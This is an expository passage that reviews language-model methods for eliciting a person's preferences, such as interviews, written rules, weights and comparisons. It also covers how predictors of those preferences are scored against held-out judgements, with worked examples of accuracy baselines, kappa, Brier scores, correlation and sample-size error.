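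A language model then reads the explanations and proposes features that the participant may be using, along with others to consider. In one example, the model suggests that the participant cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then asks about picking up garbage and stealing apples. The participant responds and can reassess the episodes if their view has changed. The suggestions can reveal a feature missing from the examples, but they can also influence what the participant thinks.

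Next, the system looks for cases that it can't judge confidently. For each episode *τ* in a separate pool, the model gives a probability *p*<sub>1</sub> to the label "respectful" and *p*<sub>0</sub> to "disrespectful". A later account, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), defines the uncertainty as

$$U(\tau)=1-|p_1-p_0|$$

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. The participant explains the episode with the highest score. The system then adds the explanation to the conversation and recalculates the scores. It is designed to repeat this until the highest score falls below a threshold, but the studies used only one round to save time.

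This score doesn't distinguish between a model's uncertainty about a person's view and the person's own indecision. If everyone were evenly torn between yes and no on an episode, it would get the maximum score of 1, even though the expected information gain from a yes-or-no answer would be zero. Asking for an explanation reduces the problem, because a person who can't decide may still be able to say why.

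IRDA stores the whole conversation, including the episodes and the explanations. To judge a new episode, the language model receives this conversation with a text version of the grid, reasons about the case and picks the more probable label. The two accounts name different OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, both far behind current models.

Explanations can express rules that a simple weighted sum can't. The participants in the apple study used 12 features between them. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Most participants combined features conditionally or in order of importance. OPEN's weighted sum can represent someone who cares twice as much about theft as about garbage, but not someone who considers garbage only when there has been no theft.

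The finished predictor can also be used as a personal reward model. Training an agent can require millions of judgements, and Blair and colleagues acknowledge that querying a language model for each one may cost too much. They suggest having the model write a program that calculates the reward, which would be cheaper but less flexible.

### CLIPR: written rules and a test for revisions

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method that condenses a conversation into a short numbered list of rules and uses the list to make decisions. It was developed for assistants that receive requests with several acceptable answers. For example, a household robot asked for a drink to go with a sandwich could bring iced tea, water or coffee, but the person may want only one of them.

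CLIPR starts with a small set of example requests and possible actions, without the person's preferred choices. A language model looks for differences between the actions that the conversation hasn't covered, such as a drink's temperature or sweetness, and asks about them. It stops when it judges that it has learned enough or reaches a limit, which was five questions in the study with human participants. The examples keep the questions relevant to decisions the assistant will face. They can also leave gaps, because the model may not ask about temperature if every drink in the examples is cold.

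The model then writes rules from the conversation. In a published excerpt, a participant asks for cold drinks and no caffeine after 2 p.m., and prefers healthy snacks but also likes sweet ones. The rules include "Always serve drinks cold" and one favouring healthy snacks. But the caffeine rule applies "after lunch" instead of after 2 p.m., and none of the four rules shown mentions sweet snacks. These small changes could alter later decisions, and someone who reads only the rules would not notice them.

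For each new request, the model receives the rules, the situation and the possible actions, and chooses one. It still has to interpret the rules. In an example from Hyk and Saisubramanian, the model chooses between hot coffee, iced tea and cola at 3 p.m. under a rule against caffeine after lunch. It picks the iced tea, describing it as "non-caffeinated style". All three drinks usually contain caffeine, and the list includes no guidance on which rule to break when no option satisfies them all.

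CLIPR also revises its rules if decisions get worse. It assumes that the person accepts each action or names the one they wanted, which allows it to measure accuracy in batches. It considers a revision when accuracy on the latest batch is unusually low:

$$\mu-\text{acc}_{\text{latest}}>\alpha\,\sigma$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy across batches, and *α* was 1.5 in the main experiments. If the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, a batch with accuracy below 68% prompts a review. The model first decides whether the drop is worth investigating. If so, it can ask the person a clarifying question and propose new rules, for example by narrowing a general preference for healthy options to a preference for healthy, cold drinks.

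CLIPR accepts the new rules only if they do at least as well on past decisions:

$$\text{Acc}(R_{\text{new}},S)\ge\text{Acc}(R,S)$$

*R* is the current list and *S* is the set of decisions made since the last update. Checking proposed revisions against these decisions makes it harder for one confused answer to ruin a good list. In a test where a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions and accepted the other eight. A bad rule can pass if it doesn't affect any of the past decisions, or if it corrects at least as many as it makes wrong.

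The check also depends on preferences staying the same, which Hyk and Saisubramanian explicitly assume. If someone gives up a diet, their decisions from before the change will count against the rule they now want. Past decisions that were used to choose which rules to keep are also no longer held-out labels, so a fair test of the revised list needs new labels.

### Transcripts, weights and rules compared

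| | Transcript (GATE, IRDA) | Weights (OPEN) | Rules (CLIPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the person inspect it?** | Yes, but it shows what they said and not what the model infers | Yes, if the features have clear names | Yes, easily |
| **Can the person correct it?** | By adding a remark, though older ones remain | By changing a number, if they know what it should be | By editing a sentence |
| **Can another model use it?** | Yes, but it may interpret the text differently | Only with the same features and a similar way of scoring them | Yes, with varying success |

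Rules are the easiest of the three to read. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's study, 29 of 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. This is only limited evidence that the rules predict well, because Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people can prefer a profile that predicts them no better than another. A person can agree with a rule without foreseeing how a model will apply it to a particular case, such as iced tea.

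OPEN's weights show its estimate of how much each topic matters and the uncertainty in that estimate, but people may struggle to correct them. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten topics and found that the rankings predicted their choices poorly. Someone who edits the weights to match their own ranking could therefore make the predictions worse. A transcript has no numbers to edit, but a correction leaves the model with two conflicting statements and no fixed method for reconciling them.

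Hyk and Saisubramanian tested whether rules written by one model work in another. They gave each of four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, the rules that the others had written. Many lists worked well in the new model, and some outperformed the list that model had written. The results varied with the task and the pair of models. Weights are harder to transfer because they depend on how a model scores each case. If one model rates the story about a rocket company's shares as mostly science and another rates it as mostly finance, the same weights produce opposite predictions.

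The formats also differ in how much computation they need. With a transcript, the model has to work out the person's preferences again for every new case, whereas a list of rules is shorter and already states some of them. OPEN needs only arithmetic once a model has scored the articles. But both weights and rules discard information, and a system that deletes the conversation can't check whether the person said "after lunch" or "after 2 p.m."

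### Combining interviews with comparisons

An interview can quickly establish what matters to someone, while comparisons are better at measuring how much. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, combine them for renting a home, a decision that people make too rarely for a website to learn much from their past choices. A language model interviews the renter and extracts firm limits, such as a maximum rent, and a ranking of features by importance. A program uses the ranking to draw starting weights:

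$$w_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{s_i^2}{\max_j s_j^2}\cdot\frac{1}{r_i}\right)$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's rank and *s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> is its variance across the listings. If two features vary equally, the one ranked fourth has half the spread of the one ranked first. The program uses the weights to generate five artificial comparisons as initial data, and the renter then makes 25 real ones.

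The method chooses these comparisons differently from OPEN. It looks for the pair of homes *a* and *b* with the highest expected value for the better of the two:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max\{u(a),u(b)\}\big]$$

where *u* is the renter's estimated utility. A choice between two homes that the renter would hate might be informative about their tastes, but it would score badly by this measure. The measure suits a search for one good home. Expected information gain is more appropriate for predicting judgements across a wide range of cases.

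The experiments used simulated renters and listings from Madrid. The method put 61.3% of pairs of homes in the right order when it started from the ranking of features. When the language model supplied numerical weights directly, the figure was only 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing. This supports asking a model which features matter most and learning the exact weights from the comparisons.

The benefit of the interview is less clear. A fixed set of weights scored 60.5% without an interview, well within the margin of error. Eichelbeck and colleagues think these weights did so well because they included a preference for low prices, which probably suited all the simulated renters. The formula for the starting weights is also centred on zero, so a renter's ranking affects how strongly rent counts at the start but not whether the program favours low or high rents.

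*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) accepts both kinds of answer throughout the conversation. It extends OPEN with questions about rules, questions about which of two dimensions matters more, and free-text statements, and it uses all of the answers to update one probability distribution over weights. It uses the first few turns to find out which dimensions matter, then scores the different types of question by expected information gain, with some adjustments, and asks the highest-scoring one.

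A language model rates how strongly a free-text statement bears on each dimension and in which direction. "I love volatility", for example, is evidence that an investor tolerates risk. A program then converts the ratings into a limited change in the probabilities, so remarks and choices can update the same probabilities. However, the conversion is a design choice, not a tested model of how often investors with different tastes would make such a remark.

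GUIDE stores rules separately from weights. A hard rule excludes every option that violates it, while a soft rule only counts against it. Hard rules can represent a reader who never wants finance stories, however good they are, which weights alone can't do. GUIDE also logs every answer and can replay the log, so condensing the answers into weights doesn't erase the evidence. Developers can inspect and edit the rules and starting assumptions that it derives from survey data, and other applications could use the resulting profile.

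Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios. They measured regret, the difference in value between the best portfolio for an investor and the recommended one. After one turn, average regret was 0.278 for GUIDE and 0.678 for OPEN. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and OPEN on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The investors' preferences were also weighted sums, the form GUIDE assumes.

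Comparing versions of GUIDE is more informative. A version that asked only pairwise questions started with a regret of 0.279, almost the same as the full system's, so the early advantage came mainly from the survey data and the search for relevant dimensions. Asking a wider range of questions helped or made no difference for the first five turns. After that, the full system's recommendations fluctuated, and the pairwise-only version finished with lower regret for two of the five investors. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question of a different type can disturb weights that already fit well.

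## How is a predictor scored against held-out judgements?

A predictor's score depends on which judgements the researchers held out and how they count matches. The same 100 predictions can score 84% on one measure and 0.38 on another. On the first measure, a predictor that knows nothing about the person can score 80%.

### New cases, new people or a later date

Most studies hold out new cases from the same person, like the 16 articles in the running example. A good score is evidence that the predictor can extend this reader's stated tastes to similar articles, but much weaker evidence that it can predict their preferences in films or flights.

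Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test of this kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins, each a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 survey questions and used to predict that person's other answers. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and put the same questions to the twins. Accurate answers from the twins would support the broader claim that the data capture something about the person that applies to subjects the survey didn't cover.

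When a model learns from other people's answers to the test questions, researchers also need to hold out people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. For one comparison, the researchers trained a model on these interviews and answers using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and predicted the fifth group's answers, then repeated this until every group had been the test group. A good score shows that what the model learned about the questions carries over to new people, but not that the model could handle a question nobody had answered before.

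A split by date is closest to how an agent would use a profile, which it learns now and applies later. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a panel of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. They gave models each person's answers from before 2023 and tested the models' predictions against that person's answers from 2023 onwards. In one task, the models used answers to repeated surveys to predict answers to one-off surveys, and in the other they did the reverse. A wrong prediction can mean that the model misjudged the person or that the person changed, and telling these apart requires a measure of retest consistency. The researchers also favoured people with long answer histories when they chose 500 participants for each task, so the scores may overstate accuracy for people with shorter histories.

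### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the predictor gets information about the test answers that it shouldn't have. The simplest case is an elicitation question that reappears in the test. Near-duplicates are harder to catch. For example, a chatbot that asks "Do you follow professional tennis?" has almost asked about a test article on a tennis final.

Park and colleagues checked whether the survey repeated questions from the interview by comparing every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all. A language model flagged possible duplicates, people reviewed them, and the researchers removed 27 of the 177 survey questions as a result. When the predictor received survey answers instead of an interview, the researchers removed the question whose answer it had to predict. For personality tests, they also removed every other question about the same trait, because someone who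 calls themselves talkative has nearly answered whether they are quiet.

Screening the questions doesn't remove every answer from a long conversation. The researchers estimated that the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant's mention of being a full-time student suggests that they have no supervisor at work. Such clues are a fair part of the test if the claim is that a general interview contains useful information, but they count as leakage if the claim is that the model can work out views the person never expressed. Either way, the effect on the score is limited. The predictor that used only interviews was right 69.4% of the time, and even if it got all the stated answers right, it must have scored about 66% on the rest.

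Test answers can also leak through a model's original training data. Peng and colleagues tested twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. Such data helps a model predict how people behave on average, which could be mistaken for knowledge of the individuals if the researchers report only the average match.

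Researchers can introduce leakage by trying several prompts and keeping the one with the best test score. They can avoid this by tuning on separate participants, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did in their study of editable profiles.

### Accuracy and what to compare it with

Suppose that a reader labels 100 articles and a predictor gives a yes-or-no answer for each:

| | Reader says yes | Reader says no | Total |
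|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor says yes** | 77 | 13 | 90 |
| **Predictor says no** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of matching answers, (77 + 7)/100, or 84%. But the reader says yes to 80 of the 100 articles, so a program that always gave the most common answer, yes, would score 80%. This score is called the modal-answer baseline.

Balanced accuracy gives the two answers equal weight. The predictor is right about 77 of the 80 articles that the reader wants (96%) and 7 of the 20 that the reader doesn't (35%). The average of these two rates is about 66%, compared with 50% for always saying yes. The predictor is poor at recognising what this reader dislikes, which isn't apparent from its overall accuracy of 84%. How much this matters depends on the use. Showing 13 unwanted articles is acceptable in a news feed, but an agent that makes 13 unwanted purchases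 can't be trusted with money.

Baselines are just as important for questions with more than two answers. On Park and colleagues' survey, random guessing scores 35%, and always giving the most common answer to each question scores 59.3%. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers took the most common answers from the sample they were predicting. When they took them from a public 2022 survey instead, the score was 56.3% on the 132 questions available for that comparison.

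For numerical scales, Peng and colleagues define accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A predictor can score high on this measure while knowing very little about the person. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. In the study, the twins scored 0.748, the same model without any information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

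A model given no information about the person is usually the most useful baseline for an elicitation study. Its predictions already reflect which articles are popular and which moral views are common, so any improvement on its score must come from the information about the person. A stricter baseline adds basic demographic details, to check whether a long interview reveals more than age, sex and education would.

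### Kappa when one answer dominates

Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if the predictor and the reader kept their overall shares of yes and no but answered independently. In the table, 90% of the predictor's answers and 80% of the reader's are yes. Both answers would be yes in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases and no in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.74. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.38, whereas a predictor that always answered yes would have a kappa of zero.

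A predictor can have a positive kappa and still be less accurate than the modal-answer baseline. For example, another predictor might be right about 60 of the 80 wanted articles and 15 of the 20 unwanted ones. Its accuracy is 75%, below the 80% from always saying yes, but its kappa is 0.39. It makes more mistakes than the first predictor but is much better at identifying articles the reader dislikes.

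The standard objection to kappa is that it can be very low when agreement is high. If the reader and the predictor each said yes half the time, 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68 instead of 0.38. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items and still had a kappa of zero. This happens if one rater gives every item the same score and the other gives a different score once.

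Defenders of kappa reply that high agreement is easy to achieve when one answer dominates. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that two raters who each say yes 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases, because each says no to only 10%. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares AI systems' commercial recommendations, agreement was 95.1%, but chance would have produced 93.0%. The study treats its kappa of 0.29 as a better measure of agreement than the 95.1%.

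*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) attributes another reply to Kraemer and colleagues: any measure has trouble achieving high reliability when the subjects are very similar. If a reader likes nearly every test article, few articles test whether the predictor can identify what they dislike. A low kappa may then reflect an uninformative set of articles more than a bad predictor, and the remedy is to include more articles that the reader might reject.

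The statistician Kilem Gwet objects to the chance calculation itself, because it treats every answer as if it could have been random. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but replaces *p<sub>e</sub>* with

$$\gamma=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where *π* is the average share of yes answers. In the worked table, *π* is 0.85 and AC1 is 0.79. This is close to the raw agreement, which some researchers consider an advantage. Vach and Gerke show that *γ* is actually the *disagreement* expected from two independent raters who each say yes with probability *π*. As a result, AC1 rises as one answer becomes more dominant. In their example of raters who agree as little as possible, it is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. For preference prediction, the problem is easy to see in the worked table, where always saying yes would earn an AC1 of 0.76, almost as much as the predictor's 0.79.

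Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, object that kappa can rank a worse predictor above a better one even when both are scored against the same true labels. They judge predictors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for yes-or-no answers is the ordinary correlation with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Suppose a cautious predictor predicts yes for 42 of the 80 articles the reader wants and for none of the others. Its Matthews coefficient is 0.43, just above the 0.42 of the predictor in the table, but its kappa is only 0.31 against 0.38. Which predictor is worse depends on whether missed articles or unwanted ones matter more, so the example is a reason to report several measures but does not clearly show that kappa is the worse measure.

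*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement on yes and on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of shared yes answers divided by all the yes answers from both sides, here 154/170, or 91%. Agreement on no is 14/30, or 47%. Readers can calculate all these measures if a study publishes the full table of counts.

These measures become unstable with few labels. If a reader says yes to all 16 test articles, balanced accuracy is undefined and kappa is either zero or undefined. Pooling everyone's labels avoids undefined scores for individual readers but changes what the score measures. Suppose half the readers say yes to everything and half say no to everything. A predictor that uses only which half each reader belongs to gets a pooled kappa of 1, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish between two articles for the same reader.

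### Scoring the order of the cases

Turning predicted probabilities into yes or no answers requires a threshold, and a badly chosen one can make good predictions look poor. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case the person accepted received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case they rejected, with ties counting as half.

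Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two articles that a reader wants, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that the reader rejects. It ranks the wanted article higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wanted and a rejected article, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Subtracting 0.1 from all four predictions wouldn't change the AUROC, which depends only on their order.

When the person ranks the options, researchers can use Kendall's tau:

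$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If a traveller ranks four flights A, B, C, D and the predictor ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. In Eichelbeck and colleagues' simulated home searches, the best method put 61.3% of pairs in the right order, which is a tau of about 0.23 if there are no ties. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers tau as much as one at the top, although a traveller who will book only one flight cares mostly about the top.

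### Scoring probabilities

Li and colleagues scored their predictors mainly by p(correct), the probability that the predictor gave to the person's actual answer. If it gives a 0.8 chance that a reader will say yes to an article, p(correct) is 0.8 when the reader says yes and 0.2 when the reader says no. The average p(correct) is one minus the average distance in their formula for effort and accuracy. At the time, OpenAI's interface didn't reveal GPT-4's probabilities for each word, so the model had to write its estimates as numbers.

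Unlike accuracy, p(correct) distinguishes a hesitant prediction from a confident one. But it rewards overconfidence. Suppose that the true chance of a yes is 0.7 and the predictor gives probability *p*. The expected score is

$$0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)=0.3+0.4\,p$$

This rises steadily with *p*, so the predictor does best by claiming certainty. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), doesn't have this fault. Lower is better, and its expected value here is

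$$0.7\,(1-p)^2+0.3\,p^2=0.21+(p-0.7)^2$$

which is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.7:

| Prediction | Expected p(correct), higher is better | Expected Brier score, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | **0.21** |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | **0.70** | 0.30 |

The same argument works for any true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The logarithmic penalty used to fit the Bradley–Terry model is also proper, but it is much more severe for confident mistakes, and it is infinite when a prediction of 1 is followed by a no.

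The fault in p(correct) can distort comparisons between elicitation methods. Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time after either a short written description or a long interview, but gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 after the description and 0.9 after the interview. Average p(correct) rises from 0.54 to 0.66, although the interview only made the predictor more confident. The Brier score gets worse, from 0.22 to 0.25.

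Average p(correct) can also rise because the predictor has learned how often the person says yes. If a reader accepts 12 of 16 articles and the predictor changes all its predictions from 0.5 to 0.8, average p(correct) rises from 0.50 to 0.65. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the predictor still gives every article the same probability. Li and colleagues also calculated AUROC and found the same general pattern as with p(correct), but with smaller gains and more variation. They suspected that GPT-4's probabilities were poorly calibrated.

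A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted answers occur. If a calibrated predictor gives 0.7 to a large group of articles, the reader wants about 70% of them. An agent needs calibrated probabilities to decide when to act and when to ask. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a predictor that gives every article 0.8 is perfectly calibrated for a reader who wants 80% of them, but it doesn't distinguish the articles the reader wants from the rest. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to tell cases apart.

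A Brier score also needs a baseline. For the reader who accepts 80% of articles, always giving 0.8 yields a Brier score of 0.16. The Brier skill score measures the improvement on such a reference:

$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the predictor}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

If the reference has a Brier score of 0.16, a predictor that scores 0.12 has a skill of 0.25, meaning its squared error is a quarter lower than the reference's. Park and colleagues calculated skill for 200 participants, using the frequency of each answer in the whole sample as the reference.

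### Scores that reward speed

People may abandon a long interview, so a method that learns quickly has an advantage that the final score doesn't measure. Li and colleagues ran the predictor on the transcript up to each minute and plotted the average improvement in p(correct) from before the conversation. Their main score is the area under this curve. Handa and colleagues did the same with accuracy, measured after every turn, and called the result time-integrated delta accuracy.

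The area can favour a method that ends no better, or even worse. The table shows the improvement, in percentage points, for two imaginary methods:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast method** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| **Slow method** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 27 |

The slow method finishes four points ahead but has only 60% of the area. The fast method is better for a shop assistant that has a customer's attention for two minutes. For an agent that interviews someone once and then acts for them for a year, the final score matters much more. In the original GATE results, the conversational methods generally still led when scored on final p(correct), but their advantage was not always statistically significant. Li and colleagues concluded that the methods learned quickly and then levelled off.

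Measuring improvement also hides where each method started. A predictor that rises from 50% to 62% accuracy improves more than one that rises from 60% to 68%, but its final predictions are less accurate. This could matter when comparing OPEN's statistical model with a language model. Before the first answer, OPEN's model has no information favouring either article in a pair. A language model might start above chance because it encodes some information about what most people read, which would leave it less room to improve. Reporting the starting and final accuracy along with the area would show any such difference.

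### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with people's answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Researchers can calculate it across questions for one person or across people for one question, and the results can be very different.

Suppose four readers rate their interest in three topics from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the reader's rating, then the prediction:

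| Reader | Finance | Sport | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 7, 7 |
| **Ben** | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 |
| **Carla** | 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 9, 7 |
| **Dev** | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 9, 9 |

In each row, the predictions rise in step with the ratings, so each reader's correlation across questions is 1. The correlation across people is 0 in every column, because Carla and Dev rate all three topics higher than Ana and Ben do, but the predictor predicts higher ratings for Ben and Dev. It has learned that science is more popular than finance, but not which readers give higher ratings.

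An agent that picks articles for one reader needs to rank them in the order that reader would, so a high correlation across questions is useful. But a model with no personal information could also achieve one if most people share the same order. A publisher that wants to know who would buy a science magazine needs a high correlation across people, and Peng and colleagues found an average of only 0.20. They point out that the much higher figure in an earlier report of Park and colleagues' study was for correlation across questions, so the two figures don't conflict.

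A higher correlation doesn't always mean smaller errors. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A predictor that uses only demographics predicts 3 for both, while one that uses full personal data predicts 3 and 5. Both predictors are off by one point for each person, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. In the real data on this question, adding the full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

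Some studies compare only the overall distribution of answers, which reveals even less about individuals. If 60 of 100 people say yes and a program assigns 60 yes answers at random, it matches the distribution exactly but predicts the right answer for only 52% of them on average. For this reason, Jia and colleagues report distributions separately from matches with individual answers.

### What sixteen test cases can show

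One person's score is uncertain because the test includes only some of the cases that the predictor might face. If it is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error for its accuracy is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 16 cases and a measured accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. The predictor's true accuracy for this person could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 92%, which includes both coin-flipping and near-perfect prediction. The formula is approximate for so few cases, but a more exact one would also give a wide range. At the same accuracy, the margin is about 17 points for the 28 scenarios in Li and colleagues' bread-stealing task and 12 points for their 54 email addresses. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 320 labels from one person.

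Averaging over many participants reduces this error, but not the error from using a small set of cases that everyone shares. If two of the 16 articles happen to be about tennis, a method that asks about hobbies may benefit every time a tennis player takes the test. Recruiting another thousand people would measure the method's performance on those 16 articles more precisely, but wouldn't show how it does on other articles.

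A simple model separates the sources of error. With *N* people who all label the same *M* cases, the standard error of the average accuracy satisfies

$$SE^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NM}$$

The first term is for differences between people, the second for differences in difficulty between cases, and the third for everything else. More people shrink the first and third terms but leave the second unchanged. Suppose the three standard deviations are 10, 15 and 42 percentage points:

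| People | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 16 | 3.8 points |
| 30 | 160 | 2.3 points |

Using ten times as many cases helps far more here than using 33 times as many people. No one has to label all 160 articles, because researchers can give different people different articles from a large pool. Comparing methods on the same articles, as Li and colleagues did, removes some of the effect of differences in difficulty, but one method may still have an advantage on particular articles, such as those about tennis.

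Statistical tests can account for variation among both participants and questions. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result. If only the participants are redrawn, the resulting interval doesn't include variation among the test questions. For one comparison, Park and colleagues redrew both. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the actual person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from demographics, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.1.

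## Do conversations predict better than labels, comparisons or written instructions?

In the main direct comparison, five-minute interviews led to better predictions than written instructions in two tasks and about equally good ones in a third. Interviews have also worked better than small sets of labels, but in one study about seven minutes of labelling worked much better than an 18-minute conversation. Whether interviews work better than fixed comparisons depends on which model makes the predictions.

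### Interviews and written instructions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* tested GATE on reading preferences, the ethics of stealing bread and the format of email addresses. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one task, using one method. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

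| | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People per method** | 30–31 | 30–31 | 19–26 |
| **Test cases** | 16 | 28 | 54 |
| **Open questions against a written paragraph** | Better | No clear difference | Better |
| **Open questions against labels** | Better | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Styles of GATE that reliably beat no elicitation** | All three | All three | Invented cases only |

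These results use the study's main score, which rewards fast learning. The advantage was less certain when measured by final p(correct) or AUROC, where the gains shrank most for open questions. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more confident predictions rather than a better ability to tell articles apart.

In the email task, open questions beat written instructions, but this doesn't show that they were very informative. Written instructions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all, and open questions did not reliably beat no information either. The drop with written instructions could be noise, but some participants also described rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test.

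People who wrote instructions also overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they had covered their reading preferences at 5.3 on average before the test and 3.9 after seeing the articles. For their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A person who has just written a careful paragraph is therefore poorly placed to judge whether an agent needs to ask anything else.

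The interviews may have done better partly because participants spent longer on them. Writers could submit their paragraph early, whereas the chatbot kept asking questions until the five minutes were up. A stricter comparison would prompt the writers to keep adding details for the full five minutes, without asking about anything in particular.

Participants generally found the interactive methods less mentally demanding than writing instructions. The difference was clearest for labelling and yes-or-no questions. Open questions gave the best predictions but did not save the most effort. In the OPEN study, Handa and colleagues found open questions and comparisons similarly demanding.

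### Interviews and labelled examples

The GATE study compared interviews with labels only for articles. Participants in the two labelling groups judged as many real news articles as they could in five minutes. One group received random articles, and the other a deliberately varied selection. GPT-4 then read the labels and predicted each person's answers to the test articles. Open questions led to better predictions than either kind of labelling.

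That result covers labels given to a language model. A program fitted to the labels might have used them better, and Blair and colleagues tested such a program. They recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge whether an agent in the apple-picking grid was respectful, and nine others to decide what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma. Each person discussed a few examples with IRDA, the team's dialogue system, and then labelled 50 cases.

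The researchers used 30 of the labels to train a small neural network for each person and kept the other 20 for testing. They also trained one network on everyone's labels together. The dialogue predictor ran on GPT-3.5 and learned from four examples in the grid study and six in the car study.

| | Respectful agent (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflective dialogue** | 68% | 65% |
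| **Explained examples without reflective dialogue** | 59% | 53% |
| **Network trained on the person's own 30 labels** | 59% | 79% |
| **Network trained on everyone's labels** | 48% | 77% |
| **Average time for the dialogue** | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| **Average time to label 50 cases** | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

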